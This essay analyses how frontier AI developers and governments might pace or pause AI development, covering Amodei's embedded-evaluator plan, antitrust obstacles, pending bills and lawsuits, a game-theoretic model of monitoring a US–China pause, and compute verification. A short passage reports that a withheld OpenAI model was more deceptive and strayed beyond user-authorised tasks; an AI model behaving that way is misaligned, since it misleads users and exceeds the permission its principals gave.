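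The money at stake also suggests that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a total addressable market of $30 trillion. To outweigh even a small chance of leading such a market, a penalty would have to be far larger than an ordinary fine. OpenAI, however, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

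The companies' racing doesn't establish that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is also a stable outcome of the assurance game, and the likely one as long as they can't check on each other. Felstead's explanation for the failure of the 2023 letter is that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow, which is an assurance problem. Only working verification would show whether the companies would stop once they had that confidence.

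The answer may also depend on how much companies would have to give up. A company loses little by delaying a model for a few weeks, and it may be content to match what its rivals do. If companies had to stop on the verge of AGI, one that continued alone would have the most to gain. Verification could therefore be enough to sustain a modest slowdown but not a full pause.

### Amodei's plan

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research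 before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Two developments had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to them, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

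His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
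3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which it promised whether or not other companies followed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He was therefore proposing a slowdown, in which companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have.

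The plan's embedded evaluators would give each company better evidence of what its rivals are doing, which could be enough if the companies are in an assurance game. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need the plan's enforceable limits. Amodei leaves those limits to industry and governments, and he could promise much less about them.

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. According to ABC News, he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now also develops AI, also responded favourably, according to Karpf.

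This agreement covered less than it seemed to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounted that in July the heads of the companies had wanted quite different oversight bodies. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release, and only his version would have had power over an unwilling company from the start. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary but could become a condition of selling in the market. Altman proposed an American-led forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

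David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the laboratories were already free to slow down. He was right that the law lets any company slow down on its own, and Altman had said much the same about OpenAI's safety work. But a laboratory that stops alone gets 0 in both tables, so it shouldn't be expected to stop just because the law allows it.

Karpf, who often critiques the manifestos of technology executives, disputes Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of his article, he argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. The objection about penalties is decisive if the companies are in a prisoner's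 dilemma. In an assurance game, evaluators with no power to punish could still help a great deal, provided that rivals believed their reports.

The White House took up the mildest part of the plan. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later said the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If so, it may help companies trust each other a little more, but it gives them no reason to slow down.

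### What one company can do alone

OpenAI had meanwhile held back a model on its own. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised.

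This is good evidence that a company will give up a product for safety, even with strong competitors, but weaker evidence that one would pause development. OpenAI withheld a finished model but kept developing others, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As with its training pause that summer, OpenAI made the decision itself, and no rival had to do the same.

Anthropic tried something closer to pacing two months later. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at the company. He also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

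The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when, he said, the only safe option was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that he had been too generous and that slowing only to 85 km/h would have been a closer comparison.

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The 14-day waits in Anthropic's experiment would then total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei had said in September that he wanted an extra year or two. He proposes waits of 60 to 90 days for a future law, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. On these assumptions, the law might delay development by roughly as long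 as he wanted, while Anthropic's experiment would fall far short.

The difference between 14 days and 60 is a rough measure of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait on its own. The short wait does not seem to have hurt it so far. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small unilateral slowdown hurts a company much less than stopping altogether, which the tables score as 0.

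Amodei does not want to stop altogether. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position is hard to reconcile with the company's conditional pledge in June. He might reply that the pledge concerned conditions that will not arise, but a rival deciding whether to rely on it would want to know which statement still holds.

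### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

If companies can take small steps alone but not large ones, the large steps require an agreement, which American antitrust law may forbid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, and condemn them without considering any justification. For example, if three cement makers agreed to shut one kiln each, a court would condemn the agreement without considering whether the country had enough cement.

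Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause has the same form because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a restriction of output, it would be illegal per se. The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which one developer's failed test stops similar work at other developers. The purely voluntary version raises little concern because each company decides for itself, while a formal pausing agreement risks being found illegal per se. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output.

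A plaintiff under Section 1 must prove that an agreement existed. An effective pause would provide that proof, because its members would have made commitments, accepted duties to notify each other, submitted to verification and set consequences for defecting. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". The companies could make a pause legally safer by leaving these features out, but then the pause would probably not hold.

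The legal risk therefore depends partly on whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, and competitors who punish each other for making too much of a product look very much like a cartel. An assurance game may need only verification, which each company can arrange for itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic separately invite evaluators in and let them publish what they find, neither has promised the other anything. This fits Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Relying on that remark would be much riskier for the limits on progress in the rest of Amodei's plan.

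A company could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition gives better results, so the engineers could not argue that their industry was too dangerous for it. Companies defending a pause would have to make a very similar argument.

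Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. Its risks are catastrophic and widespread, and they fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by failed tests. The scale is different, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never signed a contract with the engineer, and the association still lost its case.

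A company might well win such a case and still decide that pausing was not worth the trouble. It would face years of litigation, including class actions by customers and suits by state attorneys general, whom federal officials cannot stop. If it lost, it could owe three times the harm in damages. Its lawyers could reasonably advise against even a lawful pause.

### Guidance, exemption or statute

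The quickest remedy is guidance from the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI laboratories. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could describe when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. This would help reassure companies' lawyers, but guidelines state only the agencies' view of the law and would not bind judges, customers or state attorneys general.

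Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since a few companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could use that permission to protect their profits. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Even if companies sought an exemption in good faith, it would let them make a deal without giving any of them a reason to keep it.

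A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would deal with both problems. Companies that obey the law are not conspiring, and the government would impose the penalties that the companies cannot safely impose on each other. The law would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. He wrote that in June, when nothing suggested such a law was imminent.

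### Bills in Congress and a case in court

By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill therefore combines a ban with a pause. Its list of precursors is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, because by then it might be too late to enforce anything. But such a list could cover too much. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that existing systems would fall under it. If so, companies would have to withdraw products that people use every day, and the bill would lose the support of anyone who wanted only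 to stop the next generation of systems.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, was a priority for the next Congress.

Amodei's second essay outlines a rival law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Casar and Amodei both target AI that builds better AI, but Casar would prohibit it, while Amodei would mainly delay each new model's part in it. Companies could obey either rule without an antitrust exemption.

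Amodei also wants the federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas, and says companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees strongly on both points, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Liability matters because a company that could escape all lawsuits by meeting the legal minimum would have little reason to do more. Amodei calls the principles an early outline.

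Others have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, nonprofit groups including the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

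A court order against all five companies would do much of what a statute would. It would require no agreement among them, each would know that the others faced the same order, and a judge could punish a company that disobeyed. The order would not reach developers outside the case, including those in China. The suit also gives executives a new reason to be careful about what they say. Public warnings help rivals believe that a company would really stop, but lawyers can now quote those warnings against it.

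## Getting rival states to agree, and answering a breach

A court order or statute in the United States would not stop a laboratory in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A longer pause would need both governments to take part and some way of dealing with developers in other countries.

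Each government has a reason to join a pause, because a catastrophe caused by either country's AI could destroy both, but also a reason to cheat, because a secret lead is easiest to build while the rival is pausing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models when the reason to join outweighs the reason to cheat.

Gan's example starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that one country developing AI at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a second country racing behind it, the global risk is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. If both pause, it falls only slightly further, to 27%. But the leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months, while a joint pause can continue, which lowers the risk to 7% after 24 months. The 7% figure assumes that the danger ends as soon as one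 country completes its development. If the slower country's AI stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk.

One-sided caution can backfire. A rule capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up and has a dangerous model too.

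### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Its capability, *L*, rises at a monthly rate of

*φ*(*L*) × (*xK*)<sup>*ε*</sup>

Here *K* is the leader's compute and *x* is the share it spends on making models more capable. *φ*(*L*) is the productivity of research aided by a model of capability *L*, and it rises tenfold as *L* goes from 0 to 1. The exponent *ε* is one half, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year.

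The follower's capability, *F*, rises at a monthly rate of

*a*e<sup>*γt*</sup> × *φ*(*F*)/*φ*(0) + *δ*(*L* − *F*)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its initial speed, for a country at 0 on the scale, is *a*. After *t* months, growing compute has multiplied that speed by e<sup>*γt*</sup>, where *γ* is the growth rate of research capacity. The ratio *φ*(*F*)/*φ*(0) accounts for the help the follower gets from its own models. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap (10.6% in the example). It stops if the follower moves ahead.

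The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. The calculation is easier if the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*. With a gap of *G* when the leader stops, the follower initially closes it at *a* + *δG* per month. At that speed it would need *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months, which is the raw lead. The time it actually needs is

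*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research, *δG*/*a*, then *T* is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. When diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's initial progress, *u* is 4 and the multiplier is (5 × ln 5)/4, or about 2. A six-month lead then gives the leader about 12 months.

However, Gan chose the diffusion rate to match the AI Futures Project's proposed lead of four to eight months and catch-up time of about 12 months, rather than measuring it. The model explains how both figures could be true, but it isn't independent evidence that a real leader would have a year.

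### Why the time to respond shrinks

Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if the time it takes to discover the violation and restart its own program is shorter than the follower's catch-up time. (It also keeps its lead if the pause was due to end before then.)

Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret program that starts later needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the countries has not changed. The follower needs 12 months if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would therefore find a program that began on the first day before it caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year into the pause.

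In the equation, all of this shrinkage comes from e<sup>*γt*</sup>. If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, the time to respond would stop falling.

### What both countries would accept

In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower can accept or refuse. If it refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. A country that discovers in time that its rival is cheating can restart its own development.

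| Outcome for one country | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | *C* = (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *d* | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | *B* = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 3.2 |
| Both race | *R* = (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c* | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | *S* = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y* − *d* | 0.6 |

*Y* is the value of survival to the country, set at 1, and *Z* is the additional value of strategic control, set at 4. *χ* is the share of control the country would have after an open race, set at one half. The chance of catastrophe is *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 if neither country advances, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 if one does and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.4 if both do. Development costs *c* = 0.8 and pausing costs *d* = 0.2.

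The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race. Monitoring helps only if a country that caught its rival breaking the pause would resume development itself. Here it would, because racing would then be worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a country that was cheating. Let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which a finding would still come in time. The cheat escapes with probability e<sup>−*mw*</sup> and gets *B*. Otherwise the rival restarts and the cheat gets *R*. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

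*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*B* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

*ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. Monitoring costs each country *ηm*, where *η* is the cost per unit, set at 27. A country joins only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as racing after it has paid, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η* = 1.5/27, or about 0.056. When the two countries have the same values, they can cooperate if

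*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

for the shorter of their two windows. In words, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than a country gains by cooperating. If their values differ, the monitoring has to be enough to deter the more tempted country and cheap enough for the one that gains less.

The condition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If each country expects the other to cheat, they both still race.

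### Month 18.9 and what moves it

At the start of the pause, the follower's window is 12 months and deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. Monitoring at that rate would have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is just enough to deter cheating, because a successful breakout gains 0.7 over cooperating while a failed one loses 1.5. As the window shrinks, deterrence requires more frequent findings.

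| Months into the pause | Follower's window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer so at month 24. The break-even window is 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

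Gan states that the date depends on chosen inputs. The values of *Y* and *Z* are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the example ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
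| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 19.1 |

Monitoring costs and compute growth matter most. The speed of AI development hardly matters, which is useful because experts disagree so much about it. Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive.

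The choice of follower also matters a great deal. The follower in the example does its own research only at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and depends on diffusion for the rest. A stronger rival would leave the leader much less time. If the follower had half the leader's compute and kept pace entirely through its own research, it would erase a six-month lead in six months. Cooperation requires 6.89 months, so the two countries could not cooperate even at the start, though halving the cost of monitoring would make a deal possible again. Anyone relying on month 18.9 for the United States and China would therefore need to know how much of China's progress depends on American ideas.

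The example looks too pessimistic partly because it assumes a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the frozen frontier. Even if the leader waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If all that mattered was getting there first, the leader would have little to fear from a breakout.

Others make it look too optimistic. Monitoring costs only money in the model, whereas real inspectors could learn military secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly for this reason. The deterrence is also weak. Cheating would leave a country worse off on average, but few generals would be happy with the odds of being overtaken. A breakout at the start would still succeed 68% of the time, or 51% with the most monitoring that the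 countries would pay for.

The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would last five years. Agreeing to a longer pause does not by itself make cooperation last longer. When Gan extended the planned pause to 72 months in the version with slower development, the countries could still cooperate only until month 19.1. A longer deal would need cheaper monitoring, detection that gets faster over time, or something else that delays the point at which cooperation fails.

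### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese reactions focused on the warning and the request. According to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

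The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development. This language came from the newspaper rather than the foreign ministry, and the description of pacing as a "Cold War tactic" is a headline writer's milder paraphrase of it.

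Gan's model partly supports the editorial's point about the chips. Making the follower's own research 25% slower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. So export controls could make a pause safer for the United States. But if they also made China expect less control after an open race, China would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to break out. Gan notes that these effects would work in opposite directions, and does not calculate which is larger.

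President Trump was no keener on slowing down. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the model, a leader who believes this has a high *Z*. If *Z* doubled to 8 for both countries and nothing else changed, cooperation would end earlier, at about month 11.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The written result was a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November,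 and agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far beyond human ability.

Both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

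When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that they would draw up an "action plan" for a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

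The most specific claim came a day later from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even a detailed agreement of this kind would govern how armies use AI and would not limit what anyone trains.

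None of this pauses or limits development, but it could help a later pause or limit. In Gan's example, each extra month a country needs to restart shortens cooperation by about four months, and officials who already have a working channel could find out more quickly whether a suspicious data centre has an innocent explanation.

### The UN and Paris initiatives

The United Nations and France tried to involve more countries. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would be a real advance on the US–China dialogue. However, Guterres cannot make governments accept it, and a year is a short time to negotiate limits that neither the United States nor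 China has proposed.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". As The Next Web explained in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signatory could build any system without breaking its commitments. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

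### Answering a violation

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues contains limits, and they expect some states to stay out at first. They would begin by offering countries that join security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development.

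The offer resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. It is fairer in one respect, because that treaty let five states keep their weapons, while the AI treaty would also stop frontier development in its two leading members. A smaller country might still object that the United States and China could decide when everyone else may resume.

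The treaty's responses escalate:

1. Members control exports of AI chips and of what a country would need to manufacture them.
2. They put ordinary international pressure on a state that persists, such as economic sanctions and visa bans.
3. If pressure fails, they disrupt the project that is trying to build superintelligence.

Export controls provide much of the pressure because few companies can make advanced chips, and a country without its own supply could not easily replace the chips it lost. Scher and colleagues think that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring other developers into the treaty, or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. This is plausible for a small country that imports its chips, but less so for one with its own chip factories. Taking the third step against a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

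Members would also need to match the response to the violation. A late report on a small training run does not justify an attack, and it may not show bad faith. In Gan's model, every finding is true and public, so this problem does not arise. Real inspections would produce false alarms and disputed evidence, and a country that wanted to leave the pause could use either as an excuse.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state about to gain a decisive advantage from AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project first. Rivals might begin by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies,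 and finally bomb the data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the leading powers' position.

To keep the threat stable, they suggest that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, improve their ability to disable projects by cyberattack, and build data centres far from cities. States would also have to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. The threat could discourage states from rushing to build superintelligence even if talks failed, but it would not pause AI development, because acceptable projects could continue.

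The weakness is that the threshold is hard to locate. Governments can usually detect a nuclear missile launch, but a training run that will produce a decisive advantage may look much like one that will produce a better coding assistant. Automated AI research could also take a project past the threshold between one intelligence report and the next. A state might wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and bomb a harmless data centre. Sabotage would also be less effective once the developer had copied the model's weights elsewhere.

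### Enforcing a pause on a great power

Sanctions on the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, an attack on either could lead to nuclear war, and the draft treaty would let each veto decisions. Enforcing a pause on a great power can therefore seem impossible. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, expressed similar doubts about voluntary restraint in TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*. He compared the situation to the start of the atomic arms race and did not see how restrictions could work unless the major laboratories and both governments moved in the same direction.

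The best reply is that arms control between great powers has never depended on a world police force. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons although neither could force the other to comply. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, their treaty on those weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The countermeasure could simply be to build more weapons. Gan's model works the same way, since its only punishment is that the other country starts racing again.

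That punishment works only if a country would rather race than stay paused, and Gan's own figures cast doubt on this. The payoffs in the main example assume fairly mild risks, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The model itself produces an 80% chance for a race that begins at the start of the pause. If governments believed that figure, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to stay paused. The follower could work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the follower's growing compute has made cooperation unsustainable again.

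The governments that fear AI most would thus have the most reason to want a pause, but rivals would be least likely to believe their threats to resume development if the pause were broken. Sabotage might partly solve this problem, because a country could disrupt its rival's project without restarting its own. Against a great power, though, it would have to accept the risk of war instead of the risk of developing AI.

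## Checking that large-scale computing has stopped

Gan's model treats monitoring as something countries can buy at a fixed price per finding. In practice, inspectors need something to look for. Chips are the best candidate because frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones, which are expensive, give off a lot of heat and come from a handful of factories. Training programs are harder to track because anyone can copy one onto a memory stick.

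An inspector can easily check that a building full of chips has stopped computing altogether by watching somebody cut the power. But people would go on using existing AI during a pause, on the same kinds of chips that developers use for training. A country might also have chips in buildings it has not declared.

### How much computing a violation takes

Take a chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 when it stores each number in 16 bits. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so suppose this one achieves 40% of its top speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds it performs

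10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would take about 29 days to reach that limit. The draft's tables give 11.7 days because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Inspectors should plan for the shorter time.

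A thousand chips is a tiny share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Together, the running chips could have performed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in around three minutes. The supply has grown a great deal since. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips to equal 2 million H100s.

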